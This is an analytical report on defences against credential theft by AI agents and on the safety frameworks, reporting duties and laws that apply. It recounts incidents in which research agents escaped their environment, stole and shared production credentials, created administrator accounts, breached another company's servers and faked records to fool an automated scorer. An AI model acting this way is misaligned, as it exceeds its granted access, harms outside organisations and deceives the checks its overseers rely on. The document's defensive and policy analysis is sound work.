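Most defences against credential theft are older than AI agents. An organisation can keep a credential out of an agent's reach, limit what the credential gives access to, and revoke it when someone misuses it. The organisation can do this without knowing whether a model is inclined to steal, and most of these defences also work against human thieves.

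The table lists the defences roughly in the order they act. The last column is partly guesswork, because nobody has replayed these cases with the defence in place.

| Defence | Main cost | Case it interrupted or might have interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning public pages for exposed keys | False alarms; programs break when an owner cancels their key | OpenAI's agents and Gemini using credentials they found in public |
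| A proxy that adds the key to an agent's requests | Another service to run and protect | Theft of METR's API key |
| Least privilege | Work to set up; agents get stuck more often | PocketOS database deletion |
| Short-lived credentials | Programs have to keep renewing their access | Three weeks' use of METR's key |
| Credentials bound to one machine | Harder to move work between machines | Sharing of Hugging Face's production credentials on the message board |
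| Spending limits | Legitimate work stops at the limit | The $82,000 bill on a Mexican company's key |
| A separate identity for each agent | Many identities to issue and withdraw | Agents' use of OpenAI's shared credential |
| Monitoring | Computing power and staff on call | Takeover of OpenAI's package server in June |
| Revocation | Legitimate programs stop until they get a new credential | Hugging Face intrusion, which revocation helped to end |
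| Rebuilding | Downtime | Reuse of a stolen signing key on 19 July |

### Keeping secrets away from agents

Scanning programs search code, datasets and web pages for text that looks like a key. Many services make this easier by starting all their keys with the same few characters. When a scanner finds a key, it alerts the owner or the service that issued it, and either can cancel the key. The Hugging Face tokens that OpenAI's agents found in July were in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site, so a scan could have found them first. Scanners are worse at spotting passwords, which have no standard format.

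A key that isn't public can still leak once an agent has it. To prevent this, the agent can send its requests without a key to a separate program, called a proxy, which checks that each request is allowed, adds the key and passes the request on. The agent gets the result without seeing the key, so it can't copy the key into a log or a message to another agent. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggested this in August 2026. The chipmaker NVIDIA recommends the same approach for coding agents and calls it "secret injection".

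A proxy would probably have made the METR theft much smaller, because the agent would not have held the key. The attackers might still have misused the agents during the few days METR's system was open, but they would have had no key to take.

However, the proxy holds the secrets of every agent it serves, so it needs very good protection. OpenAI's package server, a similar shared service, shows how much can go wrong. A proxy also doesn't stop an agent from making harmful requests that the proxy's rules allow.

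NVIDIA also advises organisations to manage the life of each sandbox so that secrets don't accumulate in it. OpenAI's agents relied on a leftover secret of this kind on 19 July, although it was in the package server's storage rather than in a sandbox.

### Limiting what a credential opens

Least privilege worked at least once in the July attack, when an agent's credentials for a single Hugging Face machine did not give it access to the whole cluster's secrets. The token that the agent found at PocketOS had no such limit.

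Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies in four other countries recommend limiting an AI agent to the exact resources, operations and times it needs (*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, May 2026). Their guidance gives the example of a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. If part of a task requires wider permissions, the organisation should grant them for that part and withdraw them immediately afterwards.

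The agencies also want systems to check permissions at every request. In one of their scenarios, a customer support agent gets broad access when it starts and keeps relying on that initial authorization. An attacker who takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent can then use account functions that should have required a new check. The agencies would also bar agents from changing their own permissions. They would let an agent pass permissions to another agent only with approval, or if the system records the grant and sets an expiry time.

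Narrowing permissions without changing the tasks could leave more of an organisation's agents stuck. A stuck agent may look for access elsewhere, as many did in July, whereas an ordinary program such as a backup job simply fails when it lacks a permission.

According to Turner, the NCSC recommends that an agent's instructions make clear when it should stop and ask a person, but warns organisations not to rely on instructions alone. ASD's ACSC adds that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. NVIDIA advises asking for approval every time an agent tries to do something that its isolation would normally block, rather than letting one approval cover later attempts. This is safer but could become tedious for the person approving.

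Expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential. The agencies recommend replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. At the METR thieves' average of about $28,600 a day, a credential that expired after an hour and that they could not renew would have been worth about $1,200 to them.

A credential that expires after an hour still leaves time for serious harm. An agent can delete a database in moments, and in July agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials on the message board within half an hour of getting them. Short-lived credentials also make every program depend on the service that issues them. If that service fails, work across the organisation may stop as the old credentials expire.

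Binding a credential to one machine makes a copy much less useful. When the machine makes a request, it has to prove its identity with a private key that never leaves it, so somebody who copies only the token can't provide the proof. *Agent Authenticator* proposes a version of this that uses hardware keys. The joint guidance recommends mutual TLS, in which the agent and the service each prove their identity with a certificate before they exchange anything else. It also recommends a fresh proof before every privileged action.

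If Hugging Face's production credentials had been bound to the company's own machines, hundreds of agents could not have used them just by reading the message board. Binding would have been less effective against the agents that later ran commands on those machines. Older services may not support binding, and it is inconvenient for ordinary users, who often want the same token to work on a laptop and a rented server.

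Spending limits are the simplest of these defences to understand, but the provider has to offer them, and METR's provider did not at the time of the theft. A monthly limit of $1,000 would have allowed the Mexican company more than five times its usual spending and kept the bill to $1,000 instead of $82,000.

Choosing a limit is harder for an organisation like METR, whose legitimate use is heavy and irregular. A limit low enough to expose a thief might stop an important test halfway through. Giving each project its own key would help, because one project's normal use is easier to predict than the whole organisation's. METR considered the theft a near-miss and increased its investment in security (METR, 2026).

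A spending limit does little to protect data. The credentials that agents took from Hugging Face were valuable mainly for the access they gave, and the agents copied private files without incurring unusually high charges.

### An identity for every agent

An agent with its own account and keys leaves a record of its own actions. If it does something wrong, staff can cancel its access without stopping the others. OpenAI could not do this with its package server, because many research runs used the same credential.

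ASD's ACSC recommends keeping a trusted registry of agents and their keys, refusing access to any agent not on it, and regularly checking it against the agents that are running. If OpenAI's systems had accepted only accounts on a list stored elsewhere, the administrator accounts that agents created would have been useless, and each attempt to use one would have been a clear warning.

Identifying agents can help outsiders too. The NCSC encourages organisations to make their agents' activity easy for others to trace, for example by using internet addresses that anyone can look up and adding identifying information to outgoing messages. With reliable labels, Hugging Face could have learned whose agents had broken in, and RubyGems' maintainers could have contacted OpenAI while the uploads were still going on.

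The main difficulty with giving each agent its own identity is the number of agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands within days in July, and somebody would have had to issue an identity to each one and later withdraw it. Agents that start helpers add to the number of identities needed, sometimes for tasks that last only minutes. In practice, issuing and withdrawing identities would have to be automatic.

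Standards bodies have not yet agreed on how to do it. The NIST concept paper by Booth and colleagues, a draft from February 2026, proposes a demonstration project. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, NIST is asking industry and government how organisations should identify and control agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November conference session on NIST's next steps.

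The NCSC's August advice is also temporary, and formal guidance will replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The centre's earlier advice relied on ETSI EN 304 223, a European Telecommunications Standards Institute standard that sets basic security requirements for AI systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* summarises the relevant rule as giving agents the minimum access they need for the shortest time.

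A remaining technical question is how an agent should prove its identity to a service run by another organisation. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* cites a proposal on agent authentication at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. OpenAI notes that the proposal is an individual draft, not an IETF standard.

The agencies agree that each agent should have a separate identity, narrow permissions and short-lived credentials. They have much less evidence about how well these measures work for agents in particular. ASD's ACSC warns that gaps in current evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. Partly for this reason, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. Many organisations are evidently not following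 this advice, since the same guidance says agents are increasingly used in critical infrastructure and defence.

### Detecting misuse and cleaning up

Monitoring can reveal a stolen credential when someone uses it unusually, such as from a new place or at a much higher rate. The NCSC recommends recording what agents do in their sandboxes and on the network, and keeping their transcripts. The records should be impossible to alter, where the technology allows, so that investigators can trust them. The NCSC also suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people can watch.

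An alert alone isn't enough. In June, OpenAI staff let the test continue after an alert, and the agents kept their administrator access for another week.

OpenAI has since changed the rule for such decisions. In August 2026, it said that its most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors.

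OpenAI believes this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate after the event, when it knew what to look for, and it used that knowledge to improve its searches.

Revoking a credential disables every copy at once, which is why it worked so well for Hugging Face. But the defender has to know which credentials the intruder has, and an intruder who reads 956 stored secrets in a day leaves many to replace. Replacing a signing key is even more disruptive, because every token issued with the old key stops working and all the legitimate users and programs have to get new ones. An organisation that is unsure whether a key has been stolen may therefore be tempted to wait.

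Rebuilding a machine removes the accounts and programs an intruder has left behind. OpenAI rebuilt its package server this way on 6 July, but less than two days later agents reached the internet through another flaw in the same software. After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI wiped the machines it knew were compromised and began to rebuild the whole cluster, its database and its storage. It also removed the package server from the agents' environment. This second response took more work, but it didn't depend on finding every flaw in that server.

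### What OpenAI changed

On 5 and 6 July, before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI withdrew the shared package-server credential from new research runs. This did not prevent the intrusion, because the agents did not need that credential to reach the internet.

The larger changes began on 20 July. OpenAI at first blocked all outgoing network access from the environment where its research agents run code. It also required every agent to work inside a small virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. This isolates the agent from the physical machine more strongly than an ordinary container does.

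Under OpenAI's longer-term plan, high-risk runs have no route to the internet, even through another service. If their work requires web content, they may use only a store of saved pages. Two independent sets of network controls enforce the restriction, so that one failure should not open a way out. OpenAI also says it has removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active even when no task needs them.

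These changes slowed OpenAI's research. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many other jobs were waiting to move to the new environment.

In October, OpenAI went further and ended internet access for its most advanced models during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls the replacement "an offline world". Training without the internet would have blocked both stages of the July pattern, because agents could not have found exposed credentials on public pages or used them on outside services. It would not by itself have protected the secrets inside OpenAI's network that agents reached on 19 July.

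Few of OpenAI's customers could copy this defence completely, because their agents often need email, websites or cloud services. The NCSC describes four levels of network access, from unrestricted access to no outside connection, with the model running locally. Between these extremes, an organisation can block all connections by default and allow only those a task requires.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from training to release. A training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research job, which stops the model's output within 35 seconds. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 highlights both measures in its summary, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

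The 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a problem, and then gave staff another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If those targets still apply and each step takes the full time, a job could run for about an hour after detection before it stops. That would have been fast enough to make a difference on 11 July, when more than 11 hours passed between the first time an agent read files on a Hugging Face production server and the first time an agent ran commands on one.

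Stopping a model's output does not cancel the credentials it has taken or remove the accounts it has created. The NCSC advises that "pulling the plug" on an agent may mean cutting its network access and its connection to the model, as well as stopping its program. During the July incidents, OpenAI's staff had to take several of these steps separately.

### How much production safeguards reduced break-ins

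In a preliminary test by OpenAI, its product harness and instructions cut break-ins during ExploitGym to less than 1% of the rate seen with the simple, general instructions used for research models. For example, if 200 of every 1,000 runs had compromised outside systems with the research instructions, fewer than two would do so with the product set-up.

This is a large effect for a change that leaves the model untouched. It suggests that clear limits on what an agent may do can matter a great deal. Anthropic similarly found that a direct note from the operator stopped Claude Opus 4.7 from engaging with a real company's system.

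The result is hard to generalise, however. OpenAI gives it as a ratio, without the number of runs or the underlying rates. It says the rate "can drop" this far, which may describe the best result rather than the average. One passage of its report names the ChatGPT harness and another names the Codex harness, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI ran one comparison or two. The harness and the instructions also changed together, so the result doesn't show which of them lowered the rate.

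The test covers only agents told to break into a program. An agent that finds a forgotten key while fixing ordinary software could misuse it at a higher or lower rate.

Even a hundredfold reduction might leave some break-ins when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so the same reduction would have left seven. One agent both found the users' tokens and was the first to gain access to production files. With only seven agents, the attack might have failed because they would have had far fewer discoveries to share. This is unclear from the test because OpenAI does not say whether its agents could communicate.

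OpenAI also tested its auto-review system on records of runs from the July attack. The system can block a risky action or ask the user first, and OpenAI found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run checked. Blocking even one early action could have changed what followed, so the test can't show how far the attack would have got with the system in place.

OpenAI will presumably need to measure what each new model can do without its product safeguards. Those tests will have to rely on isolation, credentials with narrow permissions and people who are ready to stop a run.

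## What do company safety rules and laws require?

AI companies mostly decide for themselves which defences to use. The largest developers publish frameworks that set out when a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all once treated the ability to self-replicate as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but all three later removed that trigger.

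California and the European Union now require large AI developers to manage severe risks and report some incidents. These laws cover the events of 2026 poorly. For example, the July attack on Hugging Face probably did not meet California's definition of a reportable incident. Laws against hacking generally apply only if a human intended the break-in.

### How replication left the frameworks

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, required stricter safeguards for any model capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation". In October 2024, Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and prepare stronger safeguards sooner, but those safeguards would no longer apply automatically. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had chosen replication partly to have some threshold while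 it learned more about the threats. It had since concluded that the level of replication it first had in mind did not require the stricter safeguards.

Air and colleagues report that Anthropic removed self-replication from the thresholds in its safety policy when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current text confirms this. Two of the four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, and a third concerns AI that could automate research. The fourth covers misaligned systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. If an agent stole credentials, that could be evidence that the model had reached the fourth threshold, but the ability to copy itself does not trigger any threshold on its own.

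The rewrite also weakened what Anthropic promises to do when a model reaches a threshold. Under the original policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if one developer pauses while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained.

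That reasoning is coherent, but every developer can use it, including those with the weakest protections. Anthropic accepts that having third parties judge all developers' safety arguments is probably the best solution. The current version took effect on 8 July 2026, the day OpenAI's agents began their second escape. Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December, so Anthropic's own four incidents have not yet changed its thresholds.

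OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, listed surviving and replicating without human help among the signs of its highest risk level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Replication became a "research category", an area that OpenAI studies but that does not trigger safeguards. OpenAI explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that such areas did not yet meet its criteria for tracking, which include that a risk be plausible, measurable and severe.

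Air and colleagues conclude that replication no longer determines whether OpenAI can release a model. That is right for the *Preparedness Framework*, but OpenAI has since brought back resource acquisition in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which it wrote to comply with Californian and EU rules. This framework sorts loss-of-control risks into three tiers, and one example of the top tier is a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures".

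The July agents arguably did a little of this when they used the Modal container after Hugging Face had blocked connections from OpenAI's machines. But to reach the top tier, a model must also be better than the best human experts at most complex projects, and OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. The example is not a rule that would stop a release.

Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, had the most direct version of the threshold. A model would reach it by acquiring resources on its own and using them to run and sustain more copies of itself on rented hardware. The February 2025 version replaced this with levels for "instrumental reasoning", based on whether a model is aware and stealthy enough to undermine human control. The September 2025 version kept that approach.

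The case for these changes is reasonable. Small open-weight models can already copy themselves onto easy targets, so a threshold that such models cross would not separate the dangerous ones from the rest. Stealth inside a developer's own systems may also matter more than self-copying, as in the "rogue deployment" that worries Ajeya Cotra. However, the companies could have raised the threshold instead of removing it, for example by testing whether a model can copy itself onto defended machines and stay there.

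### The dispute over OpenAI's "Critical" level

The cybersecurity threshold mattered most in July. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

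Several AI safety advocates said in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) that the models behind the Hugging Face attack seemed to have reached this level. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the definition supported this, but pointed out that it requires exploits "of all severity levels" and that the flaws the agents used may not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer the question at the time.

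A related dispute began in February, when critics accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards against misalignment for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it could do. That defence would be much harder to make for the July agents, which worked for days.

On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* and called it the first model to receive that rating, so OpenAI had never given the rating to the research model that led the July attack. OpenAI had already shut that model down, so the rating would have changed little in practice. The dispute still shows how much a voluntary rule depends on the company that interprets it.

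OpenAI also decided that its *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dated from 2023, no longer suited its models, and announced a rewrite on 18 August. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had not monitored the model that escaped because it underestimated what the model could do. A framework that assigns safeguards according to capability will fail in this way whenever the estimate of capability is too low. In late September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed written safety arguments before any major reinforcement learning run continues, and said it was still working on a framework to codify them.

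### Indicators of loss of control

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) starts from models' past behaviour, whereas the companies' thresholds mostly concern what models could do. IST calls a worrying type of behaviour an "indicator" and a documented case of it an "indication". Its indicators include unauthorised resource acquisition, scheming, deception, manipulation, self-preserving behaviour, goal misgeneralisation and behavioural drift.

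IST's scale runs from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, where the means of controlling AI systems have fundamentally failed. Events reach Level 2 when they spread from test environments to live systems and several of them show the same indicator. IST put the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's first three incidents and the UK AI Security Institute's case at this level because all involved unauthorised resource acquisition. It was most concerned by the UK case, which also involved deception and manipulation.

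An outsider can apply this indicator without seeing an agent's reasoning, but it covers very different gains. Claude Mythos 5 registering a free email account and the July agents taking over a cluster could both qualify. The level shows that a pattern has appeared in real systems, but it is a much weaker guide to how much an agent gained or how hard it would be to stop.

### What developers have to report

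California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, so it may leave out some very capable ones. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover risks from models the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

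A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The table compares the law's four types of incident with the July attack.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Did the July attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft of them, that leads to death or injury | No; no account describes an injury or stolen weights |
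| Harm from a "catastrophic risk": more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage | No; the known damage was far smaller |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | No; no account describes an injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

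Only the last type might apply. ExploitGym was meant to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exception for tests may not help the company. The agents faked records, but apparently to fool the automated scorer rather than OpenAI's staff. Lawyers could dispute whether a scorer counts as "monitoring". Anthropic's and Google's incidents seem even less likely to qualify, because the models mainly attacked outsiders and did not deceive their developers.

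SB 53 may have more effect by requiring companies to follow their published frameworks, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI has named its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the document that meets this requirement. Its promise to halt development at the Critical level is in the *Preparedness Framework* instead. California might therefore not be able to enforce that promise in the same way, though the law also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

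The EU's AI Act is broader. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, but Meta refused.

The code requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks, including loss of control. Its definition of loss of control lists self-replication and "power-seeking behaviour" among the possible sources. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a document on METR's website, contains the same definition. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a similar one but leaves out self-replication and power-seeking.

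Under the code, a signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including a cyberattack or the model copying its own weights to an outside system. This applies even if the breach causes no deaths and less than a billion dollars in losses. OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, so the five-day deadline would have been 25 July.

The main doubt is whether the duty covers the research model, which OpenAI never put on the market. But GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, and one of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face production server, so there is a fairly strong case that the duty required a report. The same reasoning could apply to Gemini's three intrusions, which Google learned of in July, but Google might argue that they were not "serious" because Gemini caused no harm. The Commission's power to fine developers of these models began only on 2 August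 2026.

Reports to a regulator may never become public. California exempts them from public records requests and plans to publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027. Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from voluntary disclosure. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and a new process for reporting problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The incidents involved unreleased models, and some included misused credentials (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*).

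METR wants developers to log every such incident and let independent researchers investigate the worst. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent*, METR had already documented 44 cases at major developers in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. Its researchers would want to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so neither a 15-day nor a 5-day report could provide one.

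### Hacking laws and an agent without legal intent

The law firm Lewis Silkin distinguishes attacks in which a person uses AI from incidents that an agent causes itself. The first kind is legally familiar. In the Sysdig case, for example, a human attacker intended to steal cloud credentials and used an agent as a tool to harvest them.

Prosecution is much harder when an agent breaks into a system without anyone intending it to. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires that the person knew the access was unauthorised. An agent is not a legal person, so a prosecutor would have to show that a human or a company had that intent or knowledge. OpenAI told its agents to break into test programs that it was entitled to attack, and its instructions ruled out other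 routes. On the public evidence, nobody at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

That could change if staff knew that agents were breaking into another company and let them continue. OpenAI's decision to continue after the June alert would probably not be enough, because that alert concerned OpenAI's own server.

Whether access is unauthorised also depends on how the credential was obtained. If a person had taken and used Hugging Face's production credentials, the access would plainly have been unauthorised. A token left on a public page is a less obvious case, but its owner's carelessness does not give others permission to enter the account. The most doubtful case is an agent misusing a credential it was given. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not break the US law by searching a database for an improper purpose,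 because he was allowed to use that database. By the same logic, an agent that uses a token it was given for the wrong purpose may not have gained unauthorised access, though intentional damage is a separate offence.

### Who might have to pay

A victim can also sue under the US hacking law, but must show the same intentional violation, and the law excludes claims for negligent software design. A company in Hugging Face's position would probably have a better chance with an ordinary negligence claim. It would need to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the company's loss.

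The strongest evidence against OpenAI would be that it switched off safeguards, received an alert in June and restarted the test on a server that agents had already taken over. OpenAI could reply that it had tried to isolate the agents and did not know about the flaw that let them escape. Later defendants will find it harder to call such an escape unforeseeable. Even a plaintiff with a good claim might recover little, because US courts often limit negligence claims for purely financial losses.

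California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove the other elements of the claim.

Several parties might share the blame. In Anthropic's incidents, the testing company Irregular ran test environments that were connected to the internet by mistake. A user who published a working token may have contributed to the loss, and so may a business that gave its coding agent a token with too much access. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and don't require proof of fault. However, they compensate individuals, so they would not cover a company's cost of cleaning up its servers.

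Getting evidence may be a bigger obstacle than legal theory. The law firm Lowenstein notes that the party that caused the intrusion often holds the main record of it, and may not look at that record until something prompts it to. The organisations that Anthropic contacted had not detected the activity themselves, but Hugging Face found the intrusion and contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. Lowenstein's statement that the affected companies did not detect the activity themselves is therefore only partly right. The firm advises companies to require notice in their contracts with AI vendors, though a victim may have no contract with the developer. According to IST, a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records after the July disclosure.

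### Proposals in Congress and checks on cloud customers

Three proposals before the US Congress would go further, according to "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026). None had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

The SAFE AI Act bears most directly on stolen credentials, because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A victim would no longer have to find a person who meant the agent to break in. The act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see models that the public never uses. But it is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced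 model. That requirement alone would not have covered the July research model, because OpenAI never planned to release it.

In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI cites the Hugging Face attack and asks governments to require developers, users, and companies that host or deploy models to secure the systems they control. Spreading responsibility this widely might improve the handling of exposed keys, but it could also let a developer blame a victim's weak security.

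Identity checks on cloud customers are another way to keep agents from renting machines. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trains a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not made this a binding rule by the end of 2025.

Such checks would stop some agents from opening accounts but would do little to stop them from using stolen ones. A second check when an account first rents AI chips or turns on an AI service would be more useful against thieves. Neither check would apply to an agent that breaks into a machine directly, because it never becomes a cloud company's customer.
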